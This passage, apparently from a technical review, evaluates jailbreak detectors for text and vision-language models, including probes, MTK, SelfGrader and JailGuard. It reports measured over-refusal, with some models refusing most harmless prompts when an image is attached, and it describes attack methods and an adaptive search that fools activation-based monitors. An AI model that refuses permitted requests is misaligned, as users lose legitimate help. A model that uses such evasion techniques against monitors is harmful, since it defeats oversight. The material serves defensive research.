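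The equivalent test for Anthropic's exchange classifier would pair the same answer with two questions, only one of which makes the answer harmful. Red-teaming measures whether the whole system resists attacks, so it can't separate the benefit of seeing the question from the benefit of having a better classifier.

A detector can use the relation between two texts only if both are in its input. Scanning a long message in segments, as Meta advises for Llama Prompt Guard 2, could therefore separate the parts of a split request. Processing the whole conversation at every turn avoids this but takes more computation. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that needs less because it compresses each turn, compares the compressed versions and returns to the details where necessary.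 On 14,038 conversations, it reached an F1 of 0.939, about 0.07 above Claude Opus 4.7, with half that model's false-positive rate. Hu and colleagues work at the security company Zscaler and were testing their own design.

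## Signals in a model's internal states

SafeDream and the first screen in Anthropic's final system both work on the protected model's activations rather than on the text. This is appealing because the model has to interpret the prompt anyway. If it has recognised that the butler's scene is about a wine stain, or decoded "erq jvar" as "red wine", a small classifier might detect this with very little extra computation. The same signal could then be used for both coherent and obfuscated attacks. But activations also carry information about a prompt's language, length and phrasing, and a classifier trained on them may use any of these instead of the prompt's meaning.

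### From activations to a score

A hidden state is the list of activations for one token at one layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, this list has 3,584 numbers. Detectors often use the last token's hidden state because it can contain information from the whole prompt.

A linear probe turns the list into one score. *NeuroBreak* (2025) gives the usual formula:

P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

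Here h is the hidden state, and w·h is the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by a learned weight. Training adjusts the weights and the constant b but leaves the language model unchanged. In *NeuroBreak*'s own test, the probe's accuracy rose from 76% in early layers to 93% in later ones.

A nearest-neighbour score uses labelled reference prompts instead of weights. The detector sorts the references by how close their hidden states are to the new prompt's, then records the position of the first harmless one. Position 1 means the closest reference is harmless.

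Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers. Three harmless references are at (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 1), and three harmful ones are at (4, 5), (5, 4) and (5, 5). A probe with both weights at 1 and a constant of −6 separates the two groups. The table shows two invented prompts at two layers. For simplicity, the references are the same at both layers.

| Prompt and layer | Hidden state | Probe score | Position of nearest harmless reference |
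|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak, middle layer | (4, 3) | 0.73 | 4 |
| Jailbreak, late layer | (3, 2) | 0.27 | 1 |
| Harmless question, both layers | (2, 2) | 0.12 | 1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, a probe on the late layer alone would miss the jailbreak. The list of positions, 4 and then 1, shows that the prompt was at 4 before it was at 1.

### Following a prompt through the layers

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* introduces MTK (manifold trajectory kinetics), a detector that uses such lists. Its reference bank has 800 harmful and 800 benign prompts, and 200 of the benign ones contain alarming words. At every layer, MTK records the average position of the ten nearest benign references. An average of 5.5 means the ten closest references are all benign. MTK needs no jailbreaks for training because an isolation forest, a standard method for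 finding outliers, learns what benign prompts' lists look like and flags unusual ones.

Its developers expect a benign prompt to stay near other benign prompts across the model's layers. They argue that a jailbreak starts near harmful prompts because it contains a harmful request, then moves towards benign ones as the wrapper takes effect, which is why the model complies. Their plot for AutoDAN prompts roughly fits this account. The prompts are most like harmful ones around layers 16 to 20 and drift towards benign ones after about layer 22, though they cross between the two groups more than once. The isolation forest doesn't test for this drift specifically, so good detection results don't confirm the explanation.

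The developers tested MTK against ten kinds of attack on four open models with seven or eight billion parameters. Its average AUC was 0.940, and it had the best score of eight detectors in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and attack. On GCG attacks against Llama-2-7B, it caught 95% while flagging 5% of ordinary benign prompts and 2% of pseudo-malicious ones.

Detection falls quickly as the operator allows fewer false alarms. In another test on GCG prompts, MTK caught 93% of them at a false-positive rate of 5%, 74% at 1% and only 19% at 0.1%. Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% is twice the share of production traffic that Anthropic's final system refused.

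The 2% rate on pseudo-malicious prompts comes from a favourable test. The 200 alarming references and the test prompts come from the same collection, OR-Bench, and the developers kept only prompts that the protected model doesn't refuse. They reason that a detector based on a model's internals can't treat a prompt as benign if the model treats it as harmful. That's sensible, but it means the detector may repeat the model's mistakes about what is harmful.

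The choice of benign prompts seems to matter a great deal in these comparisons. GradCuff, a rival detector that uses gradients, caught 90% of GCG attacks with a 5% false-positive rate when the benign prompts were ordinary instructions. Those rates imply an AUC of at least 0.855. Yet in the main comparison, GradCuff's AUC on GCG with Llama-2-7B was 0.570. One likely reason is that the benign prompts there came from real chatbot users and OR-Bench.

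### An attacker who knows the detector

The developers also attacked MTK with a version of GCG that pulls a prompt's activations towards the benign references and away from the harmful ones. The search worked on distances because it can't optimise MTK's rankings directly, since a small change in a hidden state often leaves every position unchanged. MTK still caught 76% of these attacks with Llama-2-7B and 85% with Vicuna-7B. The four other detectors tested against attacks tailored to them all use hidden states or gradients, and they caught between 0% and 28%.

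Evading MTK is possible but seems to weaken the attack. When one version of the search put the most weight on evasion, detection fell to 29%, but only 21% of the prompts drew a harmful answer. To estimate how many attacks both work and escape detection, the developers multiply the share that work by the share that escape. This is right only if the two outcomes are unrelated. For Llama-2-7B, the estimate is 17%, but the true share could be as high as 24%.

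These rates may also be based on few prompts. The paper describes a test set with 500 attacks, but for two of the three versions of the search, 17 of the 18 detection rates are multiples of 1/21 after rounding. If the 76% is 16 out of 21, its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 89%.

### Coherent attacks and Zulu

The results for each attack allow a rough comparison of coherent and obfuscated attacks. Five of the ten attacks mostly produce fluent prompts: AutoDAN, PAIR, TAP (a relative of PAIR), a set of persuasion techniques, and jailbreaks collected from the internet. Translation into Zulu is the clearest obfuscated attack. GCG and SAA search for suffixes, so they belong to neither group. The averages below leave out the remaining two attacks, which are harder to place.

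| Average AUC over four models | Five fluent attacks | Zulu | Searched suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| HiddenDetect | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| HSF | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| SelfDefend | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

HiddenDetect measures how closely a prompt's hidden states match a direction associated with refusals. HSF is a small classifier on the last layer. SelfDefend asks GPT-3.5 about the prompt instead of using activations.

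MTK detects fluent attacks and Zulu attacks almost equally well, whereas HSF does no better than chance on Zulu. With Llama-3-8B, MTK's AUC on Zulu was 0.949 and HSF's was 0.216, which means HSF usually scored the attacks as less suspicious than benign prompts. Both detectors use the same model's activations, so those activations must contain information that separates the Zulu attacks from the benign prompts, even though HSF can't use it.

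MTK could simply be responding to the language. It flags whatever differs from its benign references, which come from English collections, so it might flag the tablecloth question in Zulu as readily as a harmful request. The experiments include controls for alarming words, but no harmless requests in Zulu, inside role-plays or next to nonsense suffixes. MTK could therefore be responding to the form of the other attacks too, rather than to their harmful content.

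### Meaning or phrasing?

The two-number example also shows how a probe can go wrong. Suppose the first number rises with harm and the second with a certain style of phrasing. In the six references, the two rise together, so the probe gives them equal weight. A harmless request in the style of the harmful ones might sit at (2, 5) and score 0.73, while a harmful request in a different style, at (4, 1), would score 0.27. The hidden state records the harm in the first number, but the probe's score combines it with phrasing style.

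Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested for this mistake using plain requests. They trained probes on seven models, each time with one set of ordinary instructions and one set of harmful requests. Accuracy was above 98% on new prompts from the same sets, but the probes detected only 0% to 43.4% of the requests in two other harmful sets. A simple word-counting classifier did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data, so classifying those data evidently required little information about meaning.

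They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request while keeping its structure. A request to make a weapon, for example, became one to make bread. Next, GPT-4o paraphrased these harmless requests. The table gives results for the requests based on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

| Harmless requests flagged | Same structure as harmful ones | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 75.6% | 17.3% |
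| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.6% | 0.2% |

The first column is strong evidence that the probes responded to phrasing. The second is weaker evidence, because these probes classified most unfamiliar harmful requests as benign and might do the same with almost any text in an unfamiliar style. The experiment did not include the matching control, which would have been paraphrased harmful requests. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless but alarming questions in XSTest, which suggests that individual words mattered too.

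Choosing another layer didn't help. Probes on the first, middle and last layers all did well on familiar data but detected only 23% to 46% of the harmful requests from another set. When Wang, Wei and colleagues asked three of the models whether the prompts were safe, the models classified at least 96.5% of each set correctly. The models could evidently distinguish harmful prompts from safe ones, so the probes failed because of the signals they had learned to use.

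A probe in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) did better on XSTest, flagging 12% of the alarming harmless questions. The paper concludes that the probe responds to harm rather than violent vocabulary. But its average score was 0.97 on harmful requests from AdvBench, which it was trained on, and only 0.49 on the harmful ones in XSTest. Adding a second source of harmful training prompts raised the XSTest average to 0.89, but false alarms rose to 64%. The AUC stayed at about 0.79, so the extra data raised the scores of both harmful and harmless prompts without separating them any better.

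*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports a similar limitation in detectors of regulatory violations. It finds that activation scores follow a broad "risk register", meaning how risky a text sounds overall, rather than how a rule applies in context. An employee's question about how to comply with a rule might therefore score about the same as a question about how to break it.

### Pairs that differ only in harm

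Better training data can remove some of these shortcuts. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) built large datasets of minimal pairs, texts that are identical except for the words that decide the label. One pair matches a request about printing banknotes with a request about printing stage money. When a word kept appearing under only one label, they used it under the other label in later pairs, so that no single word would predict the label.

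For their jailbreak dataset, they put both requests in each pair inside the same wrapper, using 257 public jailbreak templates and four encodings. This control, which the MTK experiments lack, means a probe can't score well by recognising the wrapper, the prompt's source or its general style, because the harmless request in each pair shares all three.

Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 models and measured the error, defined as one minus the AUC. With enough labels, the error falls as a power of model size:

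E(N) = A·N^−α

N is the number of parameters in billions, and A and α are constants that differ between tasks and model families. The rule held for all six datasets, including the jailbreak pairs. On a dataset of true and false statements, the error fell from 0.18 for a model with half a billion parameters to 0.056 for one with 72 billion, and each doubling in size cut the error by about 14%.

Probes on larger models also needed fewer labeled examples. On the same statements, the smallest model's probe needed about 8,200 to get halfway from chance to its best performance, and the largest model's needed about 240. On several public safety datasets, however, probes came close to a perfect score with only 32. Wu and Wei attribute this to labels that are predictable from the words alone, which fits the success of word counting in *False Sense of Security*.

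Probes can therefore detect something close to harmful meaning, even inside a jailbreak wrapper, if the training data contain no easier signal to learn. But a low error on pairs of this kind doesn't guarantee a low error on new phrasing, new wrappers or everyday prompts.

### Asking the model for a grade

If a model judges harm well when asked but a probe fails to extract that judgement, one solution is to ask the model and measure its answer more finely. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) puts the user's request into a grading task that asks the model for a number from 0 to 9. It then takes the model's next-token scores for the ten digits, converts them into probabilities and calculates the average grade, without waiting for a written answer.

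It does this twice, once for how malicious the request is and once for how benign. By default, the final score is

s = ½·s₊ + ½·(9 − s₋)

where s₊ is the malicious grade and s₋ the benign one. Suppose the model grades the museum conservator's question. For malice, it gives a probability of 60% to "1" and 40% to "2", an average of 1.4. For benignness, it is split evenly between "7" and "8", an average of 7.5. The final score is then 1.45 out of 9. A written answer would have been just "1" and "7", with no trace of the model's uncertainty.

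SelfGrader needs access to the token scores but not to hidden states, and it doesn't require training a classifier. The grading prompt includes examples covering various categories and degrees of harm, and an operator can change these examples to suit another policy. Zhang and colleagues report that SelfGrader has strong detection with few false alarms and little delay.

They also prove that, with enough suitable examples, the score stays within a fixed distance of the ideal grade. That distance includes nine times the model's error in applying the intended standard. An error of 0.2 would allow the score to be off by 1.8 points on the ten-point scale, so the guarantee is useful only if the model already judges well. A model that believes a pretext would give a low grade with great confidence.

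Token probabilities can also help detect jailbreaks without a grading task. Chen and colleagues' detector, FJD, uses the probabilities of the tokens the model generates. They report that it did better than the alternatives on cipher attacks with almost all the models they tried. It also works with ChatGPT, because OpenAI's interface supplies these probabilities.

### From one kind of attack to another

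A probe that responded to harm itself should work on attacks unlike those in its training data. *BASIS* (2026) tested this for prompt injections with Qwen3-8B. It trained a probe on one of six types of injection and tested it on the other five. The log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes, was typically between 0.15 and 0.27. A probe that always gave a probability of 50% would score 0.69, so the probe transferred well.

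The six types include commands to ignore earlier instructions, faked completions of the task and manipulated context, but no ciphers or rare languages. All six plant an instruction where it doesn't belong, and a probe could learn that shared feature from any one of them. The result is encouraging for detecting injections, but it doesn't show that a probe trained on role-plays would catch encoded requests. Fomin's test on held-out datasets is closer to jailbreaks, and his probes did worse on it.

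A probe with a good AUC on one collection may still perform poorly on another if its threshold stays the same. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested two probes with thresholds set to give 1% false positives on an outside collection. Of 800 attack prompts produced by automated searches, the probe on a middle layer blocked 30, the probe on an early layer blocked none, and a content guard with eight billion parameters blocked 786.

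With the middle-layer probe in place, 26 of 100 benign prompts matched to the harmful ones went unanswered, compared with eight for the model alone. The probe blocked a larger share of these benign prompts than of the attacks, so it was not simply too lenient. The early-layer probe was better at telling two harmless collections apart than at recognising harm, so it seems to have responded largely to where a prompt came from.

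Linear probes are also limited on obfuscated attacks, because a probe only takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state and can't decode ROT13. Unless the model itself has decoded the request, the probe can respond only to how the text looks. The jailbreak pairs from Wu and Wei would be a good test of this, since the words that distinguish harmful from harmless requests are unreadable in the encoded pairs. But only four of their 261 wrappers are encodings. If all wrappers were equally common, encoded pairs would make up 1.5% of the dataset, and a probe could fail on every one with little effect on its overall error.

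This limit may matter less for a probe on the protected model than for a separate detector, because the attacks the probe misses would mostly fail on that model anyway. The exception is a model that decodes the message step by step while writing its answer, after a probe on the prompt has finished scoring. The second type of probe that Wu and Wei tested, taken from Anthropic's system, scores every token and uses the highest smoothed score. If such a probe keeps running while the model writes, it might catch the request once the model has decoded it.

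## Signals in images

Many chatbots accept pictures as well as text, so an attacker can also put a request in a picture. These chatbots use vision-language models, which turn a picture into activations and process them together with the words. A detector that receives only the words can miss what is in the picture. One that also receives the picture can use its pixels, any text written in it and what it shows.

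### Three ways to use a picture

Suppose the guest with the stained tablecloth types "Please answer the question in the picture" and attaches a typographic image, with her question in black letters on a white background. Anyone can read the image, but a text-only detector receives only the typed sentence, which is harmless and would be the same whatever the picture contained. The request is obfuscated for that detector, as the Zulu version is for a detector trained on English, while a detector that can read the picture receives a plain request with its purpose stated.

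She could instead photograph the stain and ask how to get "this" out of "that". The photograph and the sentence look ordinary and need no decoding, so this is closer to a coherent attack, although it hides the subject of the request rather than its purpose. The detector has to combine the picture with the words, much as it has to combine the messages of a split request. A picture can also support a pretext. If the supposed museum conservator attaches a photograph of an identity card, the attack is fully coherent.

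In a pixel-noise attack, an automated search changes a picture's pixels until the model complies with the accompanying request. The noise is the visual counterpart of GCG's nonsense suffix and, for the same reasons, is neither coherent nor obfuscated.

Most tests of image detectors use four collections of attacks, which mix these types in different ways:

| Collection | What the pictures contain |
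|---|---|
| FigStep | The harmful instruction itself, written out as text |
| MM-SafetyBench | A generated picture of the subject, the harmful keywords as text, or both joined together |
| HADES | The same three types, plus a version with pixels optimised against one model |
| JailBreakV | A mixture that includes FigStep pictures, pictures related to the request, and jailbreaks carried over from text-only models |

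*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explicitly harmful inputs, whose text states the harmful request, from implicitly harmful ones, whose text is harmless without the picture. MM-SafetyBench has both versions of each of its 1,680 requests. A text-only detector could catch the explicit versions, and could probably catch many of the jailbreaks that JailBreakV takes from text-only models. A high detection rate on these collections therefore doesn't show that a detector uses the picture.

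### Uneven pictures

An early image detector looked for the visual equivalent of high perplexity. Kao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Great Contradiction Showdown*, noticed that many attack images join a picture to a strip of text or texture, which leaves some parts much more varied than others. They measured this variety with entropy. If P(x) is the share of a region's pixels that have brightness x, from 0 to 255, the region's entropy in bits is

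E = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

Entropy is zero if every pixel has the same brightness and reaches its maximum, 8 bits, if all 256 brightness values are equally common. A white strip with black letters covering a tenth of its area has an entropy of about 0.5 bits, while a detailed photograph might have 7 bits.

The detector works in four steps:

1. Divide the picture into two regions.
2. Calculate the entropy of each region and subtract one from the other.
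3. Repeat with other divisions and keep the largest difference, ignoring its sign.
4. Give that number to a simple classifier, which labels the picture benign or adversarial.

If one division separated the invented photograph from its strip of text, the difference would be 6.5 bits. Most divisions would cut across both, so the detector tries several. Kao and colleagues prove that if the attacker has altered at least a share α of the picture, log(1/δ)/α divisions, rounded up, are enough to detect the alteration with probability 1 − δ. For a strip that covers a fifth of the picture and a detection probability of 95%, that is 15 divisions.

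The AUC was between 0.96 and 0.99 on five categories of HADES and between 0.79 and 0.96 on five categories of MM-SafetyBench. But the benign pictures were 150 photographs from ImageNet, a standard labelled collection, and included no captioned photographs, slides, posters or screenshots. The detector responds to inserted text or texture, whatever the text says, so a holiday photograph with a greeting printed underneath could have the same entropy gap as an attack.

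Kao and colleagues designed it mainly for these two collections and tested it on clean images, without the noise that a poor camera adds. It has no obvious way to catch several other attacks. A page filled evenly with text, or a single generated picture of a harmful subject, may differ little between its halves. Pixel noise spread over the whole picture would affect both halves. If the attack is in the accompanying text and the picture is an ordinary photograph, the detector has nothing to find.

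### Answers that change

*JAILGUARD* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) instead measures how much a model's answers vary when the input is altered. Its detector, JailGuard, makes several altered copies of an input, for instance by rotating the picture, and has the protected model answer each one. It flags the input if the answers differ by more than a set amount. The method rests on the same assumption as SmoothLLM, that small changes break an attack but hardly affect a benign request.

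JailGuard can alter text and images in 18 ways and combines three of them by default. Its best accuracy was 86.14% on text and 82.90% on images. These figures cover 15 kinds of attack, including prompt injections as well as jailbreaks, so they are not detection rates for image jailbreaks. All the attacks had worked on GPT-3.5 or MiniGPT-4, an early open vision-language model. The developers chose the default combination using data on the same kinds of attack.

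JailGuard did worse in a later comparison. Hua, Li and colleagues tested it on a mixture of text and image attacks with two newer open models in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025). With LLaVA-1.6, it detected 86.0% of attacks and flagged 35.3% of benign inputs. With Qwen2.5-VL, it detected 64.1% of attacks and flagged 51.9% of benign inputs, and its AUC of 0.44 was slightly worse than chance.

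Hua and colleagues examined the Qwen results and found both missed attacks and false alarms. JailGuard missed some attacks because the model refused almost every altered copy, so the answers agreed. In these cases the user gets only a refusal. JailGuard also missed attacks that worked on every copy, and these misses matter because the user gets a harmful answer. The false alarms came partly from rotation, because many of the benign inputs were questions about photographs, and rotating a photograph can change the correct answer. JailGuard therefore responds to how much the model's answer changes when the input is altered, which can have little to do with harm.

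### Detection by attack type

Hua and colleagues propose a detector that works on the protected model's activations, like the probes and nearest-neighbour scores described earlier. They first tested a much simpler version that had no attacks in its training data. They recorded LLaVA's activations on 414 benign examples from MM-Vet, a set of questions about pictures, and scored each new input by its statistical distance from those examples.

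They compared the detector with existing ones on three collections of attacks. The benign test inputs were the remaining fifth of MM-Vet, about 100 examples.

| AUC | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep | JailBreakV |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVaGuard | 0.743 | 0.836 | 0.843 |
| HiddenDetect | 0.827 | 0.577 | 0.833 |
| GradSafe | 0.851 | 0.680 | 0.908 |
| JailDAM | 0.913 | 0.961 | 0.947 |
| Distance, FLAVA features | 0.970 | 0.982 | 0.991 |
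| Distance, LLaVA activations | 0.992 | 0.996 | 0.997 |

LLaVaGuard is a content guard for images. GradSafe uses the protected model's gradients, and HiddenDetect is the refusal-based detector from the MTK comparison. JailDAM learns what benign inputs look like and flags the rest, using features from CLIP, a general model that relates pictures to words. FLAVA is another such model.

HiddenDetect and GradSafe are much weaker on FigStep than on the other two collections, and HiddenDetect is only slightly better than chance on FigStep. This may be because a request written in a picture produces less of the internal response that normally leads to a refusal, which HiddenDetect measures. By contrast, the detectors that measure distance from benign examples do at least as well on FigStep as on MM-SafetyBench.

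LLaVaGuard's results also vary by collection, but its lowest AUC is on MM-SafetyBench. LLaVaGuard is the only content guard in this table, and it dates from 2024. Wei and colleagues used Llama Guard 4, a newer guard that accepts images, only as one of three judges of the target models' answers, so their results don't measure how well it detects each type of attack.

### Separating attacks or separating datasets

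The near-perfect scores in the last row are suspicious. The detector has never processed an attack, so it can't have learned what makes one harmful. It has learned what MM-Vet looks like, and every attack in the test comes from another source. MM-Vet includes some pictures with text, so the detector probably isn't flagging all text, but pages of instructions in one typeface could still be easy to tell apart from varied photographs and diagrams.

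Hua and colleagues tested this possibility by adding benign inputs from sources JailDAM had not trained on, including questions about medical scans. JailDAM still caught 94.5% of the attacks, down from 97.6%. But the share of its flags that were correct fell from 94.9% to 56.9%, because it also flagged many of the unfamiliar benign inputs.

They then built a test from mixed sources. The benign inputs were 250 harmless but alarming questions from XSTest, 300 harmless prompts from a text collection called FigTxt, and 450 questions about photographs from VizWiz. The attacks were 200 harmful prompts from XSTest, 350 from FigTxt, 200 images with optimised pixels and 150 FigStep images. The FigStep images came from JailBreakV, the only one of these sources also used in training, but the training data included only JailBreakV's other two types of attack.

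| AUC | One benign source | Mixed sources |
|---|---|---|
| FLAVA features | 0.977 | 0.617 |
| JailDAM | 0.955 | 0.789 |
| GradSafe | 0.851 | 0.754 |
| HiddenDetect | 0.805 | 0.901 |

Detection with FLAVA features fell from almost perfect on the first test to not much better than chance on the mixed test. The two FLAVA results use different classifiers, and the mixed test includes text-only attacks, so the change in benign data may not explain the whole drop. But the mixed test isn't harder for every detector, since HiddenDetect improved and moved from last of these four to first. The most likely explanation is that the FLAVA features mainly identified which dataset an input came from.

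Hua and colleagues' Representational Contrastive Scoring compares an input with harmful examples as well as benign ones. It takes the activations for the input's last token at a middle layer, compresses them to 256 numbers and measures how far they are from each set of examples. In one version, the score is the distance to the 50th nearest benign example minus the distance to the 50th nearest harmful one.

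Suppose an attack is 0.9 from the benign examples and 0.4 from the harmful ones, while a harmless question about an X-ray is 0.9 from the benign examples and 1.1 from the harmful ones. A detector that measures only the distance from benign examples can't tell them apart. A contrastive score subtracts the distance from the harmful examples, which gives 0.5 for the attack and −0.2 for the X-ray question, so a threshold of zero flags only the attack. Adding the same kind of contrast to JailDAM raised its AUC on the mixed test from 0.789 to 0.915.

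With LLaVA, the nearest-neighbour version detected 94.1% of attacks on average and flagged 10.1% of benign inputs. A version that models each training dataset as a separate cluster detected 97.2% of attacks and flagged 15.2% of benign inputs. With Qwen, both versions had higher false-positive rates, about 18% to 25% depending on the layer. The 10.1% false-positive rate also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.1 points over 20 runs, probably because the compression step has over a million parameters and trains on 2,000 examples.

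The method adds only 4% to 5.5% to the time the model needs to process the input and can block an attack before the model starts to answer.

These rates are pooled, so they can't be read as rates for each attack type. A detection rate of 94.1% on 900 attacks means about 53 misses. If those were all FigStep images, the detector would have missed more than a third of the FigStep set. Similarly, if all 101 false alarms in the 1,000 benign inputs came from XSTest, the detector would have flagged 40% of the XSTest questions.

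The mixed test also controls for source much better in text than in images. XSTest and FigTxt each supply both harmful and benign prompts, so a detector can't infer a prompt's label from its collection. But the benign images all come from VizWiz, and the harmful ones are all typographic or optimised. A detector could classify every image correctly by distinguishing photographs from images of text and images with altered pixels. Adding harmless typographic images to the test would prevent this.

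There are two other reasons to suspect that the method relies partly on which dataset an example comes from. Its training pulls examples from the same dataset together and pushes those from different datasets apart, and Hua and colleagues found that performance fell markedly without this step. The method also failed on a new collection of attacks spread over several messages until they added five to ten examples from it, after which detection was near-perfect. So few examples could teach the detector what that collection looks like, but are unlikely to teach it a general concept of harm. Precision on the original datasets held up, so the additions did no damage there, but the decisive control would be to test the detector on harmless conversations built in the same way as the new attacks.

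This problem is less likely to affect the choice of layer, because Hua and colleagues chose it using pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with nearly identical wording. The middle layers separated these prompts best, so the activations contain information about harm. It is not known whether the finished detector relies on that information for pictures.

### Harmless requests in the same pictures

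An earlier study, *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, 2025), put harmful requests into two kinds of picture puzzle. One spread the written request over several typographic images, and the other used colours to stand for words. The study also included the missing control, 90 harmless requests in the same two forms.

The detector rewrites the input before checking it. The protected model restates the combined request in the text and pictures in plain English, without answering it. The system then gives the model this restatement. If the model refuses it, the system blocks the original input. Otherwise, the model answers the original. DecipherGuard has a similar decoding step, but here the protected model does the decoding, so the developer doesn't need a separate program for each code.

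| GPT-4o on picture puzzles | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 44% | 13% |
| NeMo Guardrails | 7% | 42% |
| Rewriting | 6% | 17% |

The rewriting step alone had a false-positive rate of 6% on harmless puzzles. With it in place, 14% of attacks succeeded, which implies that it caught about 86% of the harmful requests. The recall of 0.90 that Broomfield and colleagues report is an average over the harmful and harmless classes. Because the step flagged so few harmless puzzles, it must use the puzzle's content.

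NeMo let through about as many attacks as the rewriting system but refused 42% of the harmless puzzles, so it seems to respond more to the form of the input. Some models also refuse many harmless inputs without a detector. Claude Sonnet refused 69.4% of the harmless picture inputs in this study, far more than GPT-4o.

The test is limited by its 2024 target model and its small set of 90 harmless requests. The harmful puzzles were the two forms that had worked best on GPT-4o, so the 44% is higher than for a typical image attack. The rewriting model also has to be able to solve the puzzle, although if it is the same model as the target, most puzzles it can't solve should fail anyway. For example, the models in the study understood 2.8% of Welsh or Tamil instructions shown as pictures of text, compared with 44.8% when given the instructions as ordinary text.

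### How far a picture moves the model

Wei and colleagues process each prompt twice, with and without the picture. The words are the same both times, so the difference between the two hidden states comes from the picture.

They look for one component of this difference. They take harmful prompts with pictures and average the hidden states separately for those the model answered and those it refused. The "jailbreak direction" runs from the refused average to the answered average. The signal is how far the picture moves the hidden state in that direction, as a share of the total movement.

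Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers and the jailbreak direction ran along the first. If a picture changed the state by (3, 4), the change would have length 5 and the signal would be 3/5, or 0.6. In the experiments, the signal was typically above 0.3 for successful jailbreaks and below 0.1 for benign inputs. When the signal exceeds 0.2, the defence subtracts the part of the change that lies along the jailbreak direction. In the example, that would leave (0, 4), so the model would keep the rest of the information from the picture.

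This defence changes the model's processing, so Wei and colleagues report attack success rates, not detection rates. The figures here are for LLaVA-1.5-7B on HADES.

| Attack success rate | No defence | Movement removed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful text, picture of the subject | 77.3% | 12.2% |
| Harmful text, keywords as a picture | 73.7% | 9.4% |
| Harmful text, both pictures joined | 84.9% | 12.4% |
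| Harmless text, both pictures joined | 67.0% | 35.3% |
| Optimised pixels | 76.1% | 11.3% |

The same correction works about equally well on pictures of the subject, typographic images and optimised pixels, although the examples used to find the direction were all explicitly harmful. On this model, it works least well when the words are harmless and the request is in the picture, but on InternVL, a larger model, the same type of attack fell from 67.7% to 3.6%.

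Wei and colleagues argue that these models recognise the harm but fail to refuse. Benign, refused and successful inputs form three separate groups in the activations, and many of the harmful answers include a warning about the law or safety. The warnings are weaker evidence than the activations, because a phrase such as "it is important to note" counted as a warning. The argument would fit HiddenDetect's failure on FigStep, since a detector that measures signs of refusal would miss a prompt that the model recognises as harmful but does not refuse.

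The signal also depends on what the picture shows. For each HADES request, Wei and colleagues ranked five generated pictures by how closely they matched the words. For the same request, pictures that matched better moved the model further and made the attack succeed more often. Adding random noise to the pictures reduced both effects.

However, the signal's AUC of over 0.85 measures how well it distinguishes successful jailbreaks from harmful prompts that the model refused, not how well it detects harmful inputs in general. A detector based on it would miss harmful prompts with a small signal, though this matters little if the model refuses them. Benign pictures in four standard test sets had signals near zero, and scores on two tests of ordinary ability did not change. But those sets contain ordinary questions, so they don't show how large the signal would be for a harmless question paired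 with an alarming picture.

### Any picture at all

Some defences behave differently when an image is present, whatever it shows. In *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) took harmful requests encoded as programming or logic exercises and added an unrelated image to each, usually a white strip with a typed caption about a mountain landscape. The harmful request stayed entirely in the text.

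One of the tested defences, ECSO, has the model check whether its own answer is harmful. If the model judges that it is, it describes the picture in words and answers again from the description alone. Text-only programming attacks against Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite succeeded 83% of the time with or without ECSO. Under ECSO, the success rate fell to 10% with the mountain caption attached, 14% with a blank white picture and 12% with an ordinary photograph. Since a blank picture contains nothing to detect, the defence must be responding to the presence of a picture.

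Zhang, Guan and colleagues suggest that ECSO follows a different path when it receives an image. They call this a hypothesis because they couldn't inspect the companies' systems. But ECSO is a series of prompts that they ran themselves, so they should be able to check its code for such a path. The effect also appeared in three open models that they ran without outside moderation, although it was weak in one.

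The presence of a picture also made models refuse harmless requests. The table gives the share of 100 plainly worded benign prompts that each model refused. SAGE is an instruction to check every request for harm before answering.

| Benign prompts refused | Text only | With picture | SAGE, text only | SAGE, with picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 79% | 66% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11% | 21% | 47% | 76% |
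| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11% | 78% | 91% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 4% | 20% | 59% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% | 62% | 14% | 22% |

With SAGE and a picture, the three Gemini models refused 76% to 100% of the benign prompts. The picture explains only part of this, because SAGE made them refuse 47% to 91% of the same prompts without a picture. Claude, by contrast, refused less often with SAGE than without it when a picture was attached.

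These refusals don't correspond to how harmful the prompts were. With the mountain caption and no added defence, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 78% of the harmless prompts, yet 84% of the encoded programming attacks still succeeded. Some of the counted refusals may have been replies saying the picture was unrelated to the question, and empty replies also counted as refusals. A test that measured only attack success under ECSO would make the picture look like a large safety improvement.

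Zhang, Guan and colleagues therefore tried attaching the picture only when GPT-4.1 mini, prompted as a separate detector, labelled the text as encoded or obfuscated. The detector flagged about 100% of the programming attacks and at most 1% of the benign prompts, but only 12% to 16% of the logic attacks, which read like ordinary exercises.

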